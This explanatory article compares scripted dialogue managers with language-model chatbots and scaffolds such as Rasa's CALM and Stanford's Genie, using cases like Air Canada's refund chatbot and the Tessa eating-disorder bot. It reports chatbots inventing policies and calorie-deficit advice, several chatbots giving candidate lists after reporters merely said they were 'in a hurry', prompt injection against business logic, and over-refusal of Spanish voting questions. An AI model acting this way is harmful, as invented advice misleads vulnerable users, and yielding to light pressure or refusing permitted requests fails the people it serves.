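# Finite-state dialogue scaffolds for language models: invented advice, brittleness and refusals

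## Scripts, language models and the scaffold between them

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in text or speech, usually to help them do something such as book a flight, report a fault or find out whether a symptom needs a doctor. For decades developers built these systems from scripts, which rarely produce a statement their author did not write but work badly when people depart from them. Many developers now use large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. These models can respond to almost any message, but some of their responses are wrong. Some developers therefore combine the two, using ordinary code, called a scaffold, to keep track of the steps while a language model handles the language.

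*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents the consequences of wrong advice from a chatbot. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said that the reduced rate was not available after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but did not get it. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

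Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers have no reason to check one part of it against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

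Hallucinated advice here means guidance to a user that is false or has no support in the sources or rules the system is supposed to follow. The bereavement reply fits because it contradicted the airline's own policy. The definition applies however the advice was produced, which is useful here because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was. A language model may have composed the reply, or an employee may have typed it into a script and forgotten it when the policy changed. Scripts stop a program from making up new sentences, but someone still has to keep the scripted ones accurate.

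### How a scripted chatbot works

The dialogue manager is the part of the system that tracks where the conversation stands and picks the next move. A finite-state dialogue manager holds the conversation in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only along transitions written in advance. The designer supplies a list of states, a list of inputs that the program can recognise, and a function δ that pairs them:

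next state = δ(current state, input)

Each state has its own text, such as a question or a closing instruction. Since the lists of states and inputs are both finite, a nurse or a lawyer can read every sentence the program can display and trace every path that leads to it. The safety case for scripts rests entirely on this kind of review, and it is a strong case. However, δ is undefined for any input that nobody listed.

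People type requests in their own words, so older chatbots assigned each message an intent, which is one label from a fixed list written by the designer. "Can I move my flight to Friday?" becomes *change booking*. The label then determines the routing, which is the choice of flow or next step for the message. A message that mixes two requests still gets one label, unless the designer has provided for mixtures.

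A strict sequence of questions is tiresome when the user volunteers several answers at once. With slot filling, the designer instead lists the values the task requires (origin, destination, date), and the program asks for whichever are missing, in a more or less free order. This also saves a lot of writing, because the single rule "ask for the next empty slot" covers every combination of empty and full slots, of which there are eight for three slots and 1,024 for ten. Where order matters, the designer can add a precondition, a step the user must complete before another becomes available, such as an identity check before a refund.

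None of this helps much with off-script input, meaning messages that the current step was not designed to handle. For example, the user may change their mind, skip ahead, ask a side question or give an evasive reply. The program then needs a fallback, such as repeating the question, answering freely or handing the conversation to a person. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when users leave the expected path, and older systems have a long history of it.

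### What a language model does differently

A language model accepts any text, not just inputs from a fixed list. It takes the conversation so far, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it. After initial training, developers train the model further on examples and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and converses usefully.

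This is why a language model can handle a rambling, misspelt, three-part message, and also why it can produce a false statement in fluent prose. Training makes true continuations more likely in many cases, but the basic computation includes no step that checks a sentence against a record of facts before the user sees it. "Within 90 days" and "before you travel" are both plausible endings to a sentence about refunds, and a reader can't tell from the style which one is right.

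The way models are usually tested makes the problem worse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, which reinforces overconfidence in training. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and a blank scores nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. The paper's own test, built at the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is better than a blank only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

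The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and business. The model gets no documents or search tool and is told to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. So the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

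Current models differ widely on this. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Shortly before those two models came out, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Carbon's 11% and its net score of 54 (correct minus incorrect, per hundred questions) together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and less than 5% wrongly.

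Hallucination rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from the older question set, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate has risen again. More accurate models do not necessarily guess less. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly and had a rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems that pass questions on to outside tools, because abstaining is useful there.

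All of this measures memory for hard facts. A test closer to advice is a study of seven AI services that Innovating for the Public Good (2026), an American nonprofit, commissioned before the midterm elections and summarised in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

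Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the study went through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two routes and found similar answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. Even if the objection is right, it affects Claude's figure and not Copilot's or ChatGPT's. The 5.9% figure is more useful to anyone building an advice system because it counts errors by what a person might do next.

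### A fever check

To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of system, suppose a clinic wants a chatbot for patients who live with a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. Researchers have tested a staged chatbot in this field. One part of the clinic's chatbot checks for fever. The rule below is an illustration, not medical guidance.

| Current state | What the patient's message contains | Next state |
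|---|---|---|
| Ask the temperature | A reading of 38°C or above | Send to urgent care |
| Ask the temperature | A reading below 38°C | Ask about other symptoms |
| Ask the temperature | Anything else | Ask the temperature again |

Now a patient writes: "I don't have a thermometer but I can't stop shivering. Is it OK to take a bath?" The message lacks the one value the step requires, includes a symptom that may well go with a fever, and ends with a question on another subject.

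A pure script takes the bottom row and displays the temperature question again. The patient still has no thermometer, so the next round ends the same way. If the designer set a limit, such as two repeats before a nurse takes over, the outcome may be fine, provided a nurse is on duty. A script with an intent classifier in front could do worse. The word "bath" might send the patient to a page on washing with a catheter, and the fever check would be skipped even though every sentence on the screen was accurate.

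A language model with no procedure to follow might do much better. It could treat the shivering as a possible sign of fever, advise the patient to get urgent care without waiting for a reading, and add that the bath can wait. A strong current model may well respond this way. But it might instead explain that shivering usually means a person is cold and recommend a warm bath, or answer the bath question at length and never return to the fever. It might also give a threshold of 39°C that no clinic set.

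The good reply's sensible advice to seek urgent care would count as hallucinated if judged against the table alone, because the table contains nothing about shivering. General medical guidance could support it well. Researchers who count hallucinated advice therefore have to decide beforehand which sources and rules to judge it against, and two studies that use different ones can report very different rates for the same replies.

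### The scaffold's work in each turn

A scaffold is code outside the language model that tracks where the conversation stands and limits what the model may do or say next. Each time the user sends a message, a scaffolded system must interpret it, choose a permitted next step, write the reply, and handle anything that does not fit.

The language model improves on the old classifier most obviously in interpretation. It can extract several items at once from the patient's message, such as an unknown temperature, the lack of a thermometer, shivering and a question about bathing. The code then chooses the next step based on the current state and any preconditions. One precondition might be that the program answers no side questions until it has ruled out an emergency. The model either plays no part in this choice or selects only from the options that the code offers.

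The designer has more choice in how the system produces the words. The system can display a fixed text that a nurse approved, or let the model rephrase that text in a friendlier way. It can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document store and the model answers from them. For the bath question, the passages might come from the clinic's leaflet. Each step away from fixed text makes the conversation more natural but gives the model more room to add material that isn't in the source text.

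Anything that does not fit the script goes to a fallback or meets a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks, redirects or rewrites a message or an answer. A guardrail could stop the reply with the 39°C threshold. It could also block the bath question as off-topic, which would be over-refusal, meaning that the system turns away a request it should have served. Failing to answer can also harm users. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

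With all four jobs in place, what happens to the shivering patient depends on whether somebody wrote a row for people without a thermometer. If the table sends them to urgent care when they report shivering, the scaffold works for every phrasing that the model can interpret. If there is no such row, the system may interpret the message correctly and still display the temperature question again, because using a language model to interpret messages does not add rows to the table.

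The obvious alternative is a prompt-only agent, a language model that receives the whole procedure as text and follows it with no outside code tracking the steps. It can apply the fever rule and use judgement in cases the rule doesn't cover. But only the model's own behaviour keeps it to the rule, and light pressure can be enough to change that behaviour. Bot Mutiny recounts that NPR's reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined. Within two or three prompts, four of the five had given lists of candidates to at least some of the fictional voters, often after the reporters added only that they were "in a hurry". Those were general-purpose products and not agents with a clinic's procedure to follow, so the episode gives no failure rate for prompt-only agents, but it does explain why a developer might want the decisive step in code.

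Judging whether a scaffold is worth having therefore means asking separately whether the system gives less hallucinated advice than the same model would without the scaffold, and whether brittleness returns, so that people who depart from the expected path get worse service than the model alone would have given them. A single score can hide either failure. For example, a chatbot that keeps asking for the temperature never gives false advice, but it doesn't help the user either. Jackson and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own index, where a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

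## How rule-based systems fail when users leave the script

The patient with no thermometer gets stuck because nobody wrote a row for that case. People got stuck this way long before language models, and researchers measured how often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the standard commercial design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program that represented a trip as a list of slots. Companies began to use the design widely around 2010. Early commercial versions filled the slots, looked up the answer in a database and reported it. This works for a user who answers each question and says nothing else.

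### Five ways to leave the path

The simplest failure is a message that matches nothing on the system's list of expected inputs. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, studied RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. It could act on "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not on "erase reservation". Slides from the research firm Ipsos (2019) give the example of a person who types "townhouse" when the chatbot expects "house" or "apartment". Each gap is easy to fill once found, but designers usually find it because a user ran into it.

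A message can also match the wrong label. A bank's chatbot might have the intents *block card* and *replace card*, and a customer who writes "I lost my wallet" could need either. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*. They work at Rasa, a chatbot software company, and were proposing a replacement for intents, so they had reason to emphasize the weaknesses. Still, most classifiers do read each message without the conversation around it, and adding a new intent can make a classifier mislabel messages it used to get right.

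Systems that give each message a single label also have trouble when a message contains two requests. Bocklisch and colleagues imagine a customer who, partway through a transfer, corrects the amount to $45 and asks for their balance. If the label covers only the correction, the customer has to ask for the balance again, but if it covers only the question, the bank may send the wrong amount.

People also answer questions that the program has not asked yet. When asked for their temperature, a patient might write that they have no pain and that the catheter is draining well. A program that looks only for a temperature discards both facts and asks for them two steps later. Slot filling prevents this only if the program checks every reply for all the slots.

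Finally, the user may interrupt one task with another. For example, a patient halfway through the fever check may ask how to order new drainage bags and expect to return to the check afterwards. A script can continue the fever check without answering, or it can switch to the order and lose its place in the check. Returning to the right place requires memory, and a plain finite-state machine has very little.

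### The cost of remembering the way back

Suppose the clinic's chatbot has ten flows of five steps each, which makes 50 states. The patient may interrupt any step with any of the other nine flows:

10 flows × 5 steps × 9 interrupting flows = 450 interruption points

The only thing a plain finite-state machine remembers is which state it is in. Imagine that one patient orders bags in the middle of the fever check and another does so while booking an appointment. If both reach the same "confirm the order" state and give the same answer, δ sends them to the same next state, and at least one of them ends up in the wrong place. To keep them apart, the designer needs a separate copy of the ordering flow for each place a patient might have come from. Every interruption point therefore needs its own copy of a five-step flow:

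450 interruption points × 5 steps = 2,250 extra states

With n flows of k steps each, the machine needs n(n − 1)k² extra states to handle interruptions. For ten flows of five steps, that is 2,250. An eleventh flow would raise the number to 2,750, so writing five new steps adds 500 extra states. These states cover only one interruption at a time. If the patient can interrupt the interruption with any of the eight flows not already open, the machine needs another 2,250 × 8 × 5 = 90,000 states.

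The copies repeat the same 50 texts, so a nurse has no extra sentences to read, but somebody has to write and check more transitions. Designers can avoid the copies by storing unfinished flows outside the state, in a structure called a stack, or reduce their number by allowing fewer interruptions. If only two of the ten flows may interrupt the others, there are 90 interruption points and 450 extra states, but a patient who asks for one of the other eight in the middle of a flow is off-script again.

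### Not understanding and misunderstanding

Bohus and Rudnicky distinguish non-understandings, where the system fails to interpret what the user said, from misunderstandings, where it interprets the user wrongly and carries on. The system can detect a non-understanding immediately, but a misunderstanding may go undetected until the system has, for example, booked the wrong room.

In one study, 46 people, mostly students and university staff, phoned RoomLine to complete up to ten set tasks each. The system failed to understand 17.0% of their 8,278 turns and misunderstood another 13.5%. Callers completed 75.1% of the tasks overall, but native English speakers completed 85.2% and the others 44.1%.

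Bohus and Rudnicky then estimated what each kind of error cost. With N as the share of turns not understood and M as the share misunderstood, their fitted model is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.28 − 7.41N − 16.62M))

The coefficient for misunderstandings is 2.24 times as large as the one for turns that the system fails to understand. In a 20-turn call with a 90% chance of success, one more misunderstood turn lowers the chance to about 80%, and one more turn that the system fails to understand lowers it to about 86%.

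This difference can justify treating more turns as non-understandings. RoomLine discarded any interpretation that had a low confidence score, which raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. About 40% of the discarded interpretations were correct. If a non-understanding does 1 unit of harm and a misunderstanding does 2.24, discarding a wrong interpretation prevents 1.24 units and discarding a correct one adds 1. The policy then reduces total harm whenever more than about 45% of the discarded interpretations are wrong, and in RoomLine about 60% were. This calculation assumes that every error does the average amount of harm, which would be a poor assumption for a fever check.

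Speech recognition errors caused 62% of RoomLine's non-understandings and 77% of its misunderstandings, and a typed chatbot avoids these errors. Much of the rest came from phrasings outside the system's grammar and from requests for functions it lacked. About half of the requests for missing functions were attempts to steer the conversation itself, such as "go back!" or "Change the date!" The researchers had told callers they could say "help" at any time, but callers did so in only 7 of 226 sessions.

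### When the same question comes back

The temperature question loops because a script gives the same response to the same input in the same state. The RoomLine experiment provides evidence on what works better. In half of the experiment, the system chose at random among ten responses each time it failed to understand the caller, and the researchers counted how often it correctly understood the caller's next turn.

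| What RoomLine did after failing to understand | Next turn correctly understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explained where the conversation stood and gave sample answers | 58.5% |
| Gave sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Moving on meant, for example, that the system stopped asking whether the caller wanted a small or a large room and suggested a particular one. This works for preferences but not for preconditions, because the clinic's chatbot must not give up on finding out about a fever. A script is therefore most likely to keep repeating the steps that matter most for safety, unless the designer provides another way to get the information.

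One failed attempt also tends to lead to another. Frustrated callers speak louder and exaggerate their words, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this makes corrections harder for a speech recogniser than ordinary sentences.

Unlike RoomLine, whose callers were following scenarios, the Pittsburgh bus information line Let's Go served people who needed a bus, at hours when no operators were on duty. *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) covers its first year and some 20,000 calls. After almost a year, the team rewrote what the system said when it failed to understand a caller. They dropped openings like "Sorry, I didn't catch that" because callers started talking right after them and missed the help that followed. The recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 24.1%. Even at the higher rate, if each attempt had an independent chance of success, 44% of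 callers would still be stuck after three attempts, and more would be if failures clustered.

Among calls of at least six turns, the share in which the system collected enough information to respond rose from 49.7% to 55.2% after the changes, though the increase could be due to chance. The researchers judged that 79% of completed calls gave callers what they needed, so the system was meeting callers' needs in roughly 44% of these longer calls after the changes. Speech recognition errors account for much of the shortfall, with an average word error rate of 64.3% in the first month.

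Raux and colleagues also tested whether a narrower opening question keeps callers on the script. About 1,000 callers heard "What can I do for you?" and a similar number were asked for a bus number or departure place. The system could not understand the first reply in 52.9% of calls with the open question and 32.2% with the narrow one. Completion rates were similar, at 51.5% with the open question and 54.9% with the narrow one. After failing twice to understand a caller's reply to the open question, the system asked the narrow one, so an early failure added a turn or two without making the whole call fail.

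Typed input avoids misheard speech, but rule-based chatbots are still brittle. In 2018 the usability firm Nielsen Norman Group watched eight Americans use chatbots on phones and computers. Experientia's *Nielsen Norman Group on the user experience of chatbots*, a summary of the study, reports that the chatbots led users through simple linear flows and had trouble whenever someone deviated. The sample was too small to estimate a failure rate. A failure does not always ruin the experience, although a person with a health problem has more to lose from one. Følstad and Skjuve (2019), in *Chatbots for Customer Service*, interviewed 24 users of two customer service chatbots and found that they valued quick answers to simple enquiries and could tolerate an occasional missing answer.

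### Tessa, as written

Tessa was a chatbot that delivered Body Positive, a course to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers scripted it on a platform run by X2AI, now called Cass. The course had an introduction and eight conversations in a set order. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages, and the researchers read the transcripts looking for bad replies.

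They found many replies that did not fit what users had written. Tessa's writers had followed open questions with encouragement because they assumed the answers would be positive. One user, asked what made them feel good about themselves, wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another wrote that they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and their bones were visible. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recall feeling confident. A third gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, and Tessa invited them to pat themselves on the back.

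These are misunderstandings in Bohus and Rudnicky's sense, and no language model was involved. People wrote every sentence, and each one is harmless on its own. The harm came when the program used one to reply to a user's answer that the writers had not anticipated. A safety review of a script therefore has to cover both what the program can display and what users might say, and there is no complete list of the latter.

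Tessa also got stuck. A user wrote that by joining in negative talk about bodies, "I'm only hurting myself". The last two words set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the exchange looped for ten more lines, and the user wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back. Another user tried to find out whether anyone else could read what they told Tessa, and got a message directing them back to the course. A third sent "STOP" and "GO AWAY" and confirmed that they wanted no more messages, but got another.

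The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used the platform's tone detector to choose between replies for positive and negative answers. They switched off irrelevant trigger words such as "change the subject" but kept the crisis module, accepting some false alarms. Some repairs caused new faults. The problem with "STOP", for example, appeared only after the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID. In 26,305 lines of user messages from 10 March 2020 onwards, the reviewers found only several minor errors, though they had no scoring guide and did not check whether they agreed with each other. The new reply to "Don't eat" no longer praised the goal, but it did not challenge it either and thanked the user for thinking about the question.

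Despite these faults, the course seems to have helped. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, concerns about weight and body image fell more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group at both three and six months. The trial shows that a brittle script can be worth using, but it can't show whether Tessa did better than a leaflet or a website with the same content.

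### Tessa, after the upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded the work, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. According to Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, Cass added generative AI to all its products, including Tessa, later that year. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and rely more on automated help, naming Tessa.

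In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot, Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had gained weight and hated her body. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa gave the same deficit range. Similar advice is common in weight-loss programmes, but it can worsen eating disorders, and it contradicted the purpose of the course. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Its statement, quoted in The Independent's *AI chatbot taken down after it gives ‘harmful advice’*, called the information "harmful and unrelated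 to the program".

At first, people close to the project described Tessa as purely scripted. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had led its development, said it had a limited number of responses, according to Fortune (2023). In a WIRED report reprinted by the Houston Herald, she said that the diet advice was not her team's and that she did not know how it got there. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, then told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 included a question-and-answer feature that used a generative model. That feature is the likely source of the calorie figures, but the public evidence consists of screenshots and statements, not logs that identify which component produced each line.

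NEDA and Cass still disagree about whether Cass had permission to make the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said the contract covered it. Both could be right if the contract let Cass upgrade its platform without asking.

The author of an earlier message remains unknown. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Rauws said this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If Rauws is right, somebody added a harmful line to the script after the researchers had finished with it. An outdated policy might have survived in Air Canada's chatbot in a similar way.

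An algorithm that selects prewritten sentences can do damage by picking the wrong one, as Tessa's did when it treated "No, sorry" as a yes, but it can't produce a calorie target that nobody wrote. Some critics argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) points to the proprietary algorithm that detected tone, and Chan and colleagues themselves call the system a hybrid. But the 2023 paper's example of the danger is the praise for "great qualities", which was a standard prewritten reply, and the researchers added tone detection as part of the remedy.

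By the spring of 2023, the upgraded Tessa could invent advice but still had the weaknesses of a script. Before the shutdown, it prompted WIRED's reporters several times to accept its terms and did not respond when they asked what Body Positive was. KFF Health News reported that Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, tried some of the questions callers often asked her and got unrelated links.

### What the scripts did well

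When a reviewer finds a bad line in a script, the team can trace the rule that produced it and rewrite the line, and nobody will see the old wording again. Chan's team read more than 150,000 lines from users and the chatbot in at most 60 hours over six months, and made many of the changes without an engineer. Bocklisch and colleagues want to replace intents, but they keep the task logic in fixed code, partly so that developers can explain why the system responded as it did.

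A script also has a known scope. Some designs enforce it by giving users buttons instead of a text box, so the program never receives an input it can't handle. With buttons, the shivering patient couldn't mention the shivering unless the designer had made a button for it. Developers still choose scripts for people with eating disorders. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025) tested a rule-based chatbot that offers a single 30-minute session to people waiting for treatment. Its makers designed it with health professionals and people who had recovered.

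Fixed wording also makes a trial's results easier to rely on. Tessa's trial showed benefits for women using a program whose possible replies the researchers had written or approved. After the upgrade, the program on NEDA's website was still called Tessa, but it was no longer the one the trial had tested.

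## Turning free speech into moves the script allows

The upgrade to Tessa probably let a language model write directly to users. Developers can instead limit the model to sending the program short instructions from a fixed list, so users still receive only sentences that a person wrote.

### How CALM reads a message

In Rasa's CALM system, which Bocklisch and colleagues described in 2024, a developer writes each task as a flow, a short list of steps. A minimal flow for a money transfer collects the recipient, collects the amount and starts the transfer. The developer also gives each slot a type, such as text or number, and writes the question that asks the customer to fill it. The flow doesn't specify what the customer might say, and the developer supplies no example messages.

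Each message then goes through four stages:

1. The language model reads the transcript and the descriptions of the flows, and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three of them.
2. Code checks the commands and updates its record of the conversation.
3. If the customer has left the expected path, code adds a repair pattern, a ready-made flow for that kind of departure.
4. Code runs the current flow until it needs another answer.

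The model chooses from seven commands. StartFlow and CancelFlow begin and abandon a task, and SetSlot records a value. Clarify makes the program ask which of several flows the customer wants. KnowledgeAnswer looks something up in a document store, ChitChat handles small talk, and HumanHandoff brings in a person.

The model turns "I want to transfer $55 to John" into StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) and SetSlot(amount, 55), so the program doesn't need to ask for the recipient or the amount. When a customer corrects an amount and asks for a balance in the same message, the model outputs both SetSlot(amount, 45) and StartFlow(check_balance), whereas a single-label classifier could capture only one of the two requests. Reading the transcript also helps the model interpret messages that mean little on their own. If the program asks whether a passenger is travelling in economy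 class and the passenger replies "sadly", the model records a yes. If a customer types only "card", the system asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it.

The patient with no thermometer would do somewhat better here than with an intent classifier. The model could send the bath question to KnowledgeAnswer, but it could record the shivering with SetSlot only if the clinic had created a slot for it.

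The code's check in the second stage is limited to things such as whether a flow exists and whether an amount is a number. Suppose the patient writes, "I was 38.5 last night but I'm 37 now," and the model issues SetSlot(temperature, 37). The value has the right type and falls in a plausible range, so the program moves on to other symptoms without recording last night's fever.

The restrictions on commands do protect the steps of a flow, because a command can fill a slot or start a flow but can't directly remove or rewrite one that is already running. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the model into a message. A manipulated model could still fill a slot with a false value, so developers have to guard important slots. In a longer version of the transfer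 flow, code checks the balance, and a setting makes the program ask for final confirmation before accepting an answer, so the model can't supply the customer's "yes" in advance.

### One copy of each flow

CALM keeps unfinished flows on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Each entry records a flow and the step it has reached, and code always runs the top entry. The table below shows how the clinic's chatbot might use a stack.

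| Patient's message | Commands | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| "I think I have a fever" | StartFlow(fever_check) | Fever check, asking for the temperature |
| "Hang on, I need to order drainage bags" | StartFlow(order_bags) | Order bags, asking how many; fever check, asking for the temperature |
| "Ten. No, make it twelve" | SetSlot(bags, 12) | Order bags, asking the patient to confirm; fever check, asking for the temperature |
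| "Yes" | SetSlot(confirm_order, true) | Fever check, asking for the temperature |

When the order is complete, code removes the top entry from the stack and returns to the fever check underneath, at the step where the patient left it. Another patient who ordered bags while booking an appointment would return to the booking. Both use the same ordering flow, because the place to return to is stored as data instead of being built into the state. Ten flows of five steps therefore require only 50 written steps, whereas a plain finite-state machine needs 2,250 extra states just to handle single interruptions. An eleventh flow adds five steps, and an interruption within an interruption adds one more entry to the stack.

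All those combinations can still occur, though. The code works them out during the conversation, so a nurse can review every flow without seeing how two of them behave together. If the fever check and the appointment flow both used a slot called "date", for instance, a value from one could end up in the other. Rasa's *Flow Steps* documentation describes a setting that controls whether a slot keeps its value after its flow ends, and this risk is one reason to choose that setting carefully.

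The repair patterns work on the same stack. They cover cancellations, corrections, interruptions, requests for more information, unclear messages and asides such as "just one moment". Each has a default version that developers can replace. In one test conversation from Bocklisch and colleagues' paper, the program asks a customer to confirm a transfer of $100 to John. The customer writes, "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110." The program updates the amount and asks for confirmation again, so it can't treat approval of $100 as approval of $110.

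In a less reassuring conversation from the same paper, the program asks a customer to confirm a $50 transfer, and the customer replies, "yes, and btw are there any fees associated with the sending?" The program answers that there are none and completes the transfer in the same turn. This was harmless, but if there had been a fee, the customer would have learned about it only as the transfer went through. The program handled both parts of the message correctly but treated the "yes" as independent of the question, which a careful bank clerk might not have done.

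### The 71-conversation test

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and once with Rasa's older intent-based tools, and tested both on 71 conversations of 2 to 19 turns. The CALM version passed 95.8% of them and the intent-based version passed 47.9%.

| Type of conversation | Tests | CALM passed | Intent-based build passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 24 | 24 | 22 |
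| Corrections | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Digressions | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Cancellations | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Input validation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ambiguous requests | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Negations | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Questions answered from documents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Repetitions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Small talk | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two builds performed almost equally when the customer stayed on the expected path. On the other 47 conversations, CALM passed 44 and the older build passed 12. This is the pattern one would hope for from a fix for brittleness. Corrections and digressions account for most of the gap.

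Rasa sells CALM, however, and its employees built both versions using these same 71 conversations as a guide. The test therefore shows what developers can achieve when they know the conversations in advance. They also kept the effort roughly equal, at 1,169 lines of code and data for CALM and 1,713 for the older build. CALM came with ready-made repair patterns, whereas the older build needed its own rules for every correction. It passed none of the 13 corrections but could presumably have passed some with more rules, so its score does not show the best that intent-based systems can do.

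More importantly, each conversation tested a different path, and none tested different ways of saying the same thing, which is the variation the language model is there to handle. The model was GPT-4, which is several generations old, and Bocklisch and colleagues left comparisons with other models for later. In the documentation for a demonstration assistant, Rasa sorts the tests into passing, failing and flaky, and warns that results may vary with the model. As the flaky category suggests, the reading stage can vary from run to run, even though the code behind it behaves the same each time.

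### Readers in other systems

Researchers at Stanford tested a similar division of labour on people who chose their own words. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their system, Genie, in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*. A developer writes a form with fields and conditions, and a language model turns each message into changes to the form. Code then decides what the program does next, such as asking for a missing field or confirming a value, and a second model call puts this into words. Unlike CALM, which gives its model the whole transcript, Genie provides only the form and the previous turn, because Joshi and colleagues argue that models overlook details in long histories.

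Sixty-two people used either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, which lets a model trigger outside programs. Both systems had the same search tool. Users completed their task 82.8% of the time with Genie and 21.8% with GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure comes from only about ten conversations per task, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

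Joshi and colleagues also measured how often the model translated a message correctly, a figure missing from the CALM test. It was correct in 93.8% of turns for restaurant bookings, 94.1% for course enrolment and 85.8% for university support tickets, where it had to choose among seven forms, compared with two for restaurants. In course enrolment, the model misread seven or eight turns among roughly ten students, yet 80% of them enrolled successfully. The misreadings may have clustered in the failed conversations, or students may have noticed and corrected them. Genie makes correction easier by restating the question it is answering and asking for confirmation before any action with outside effects.

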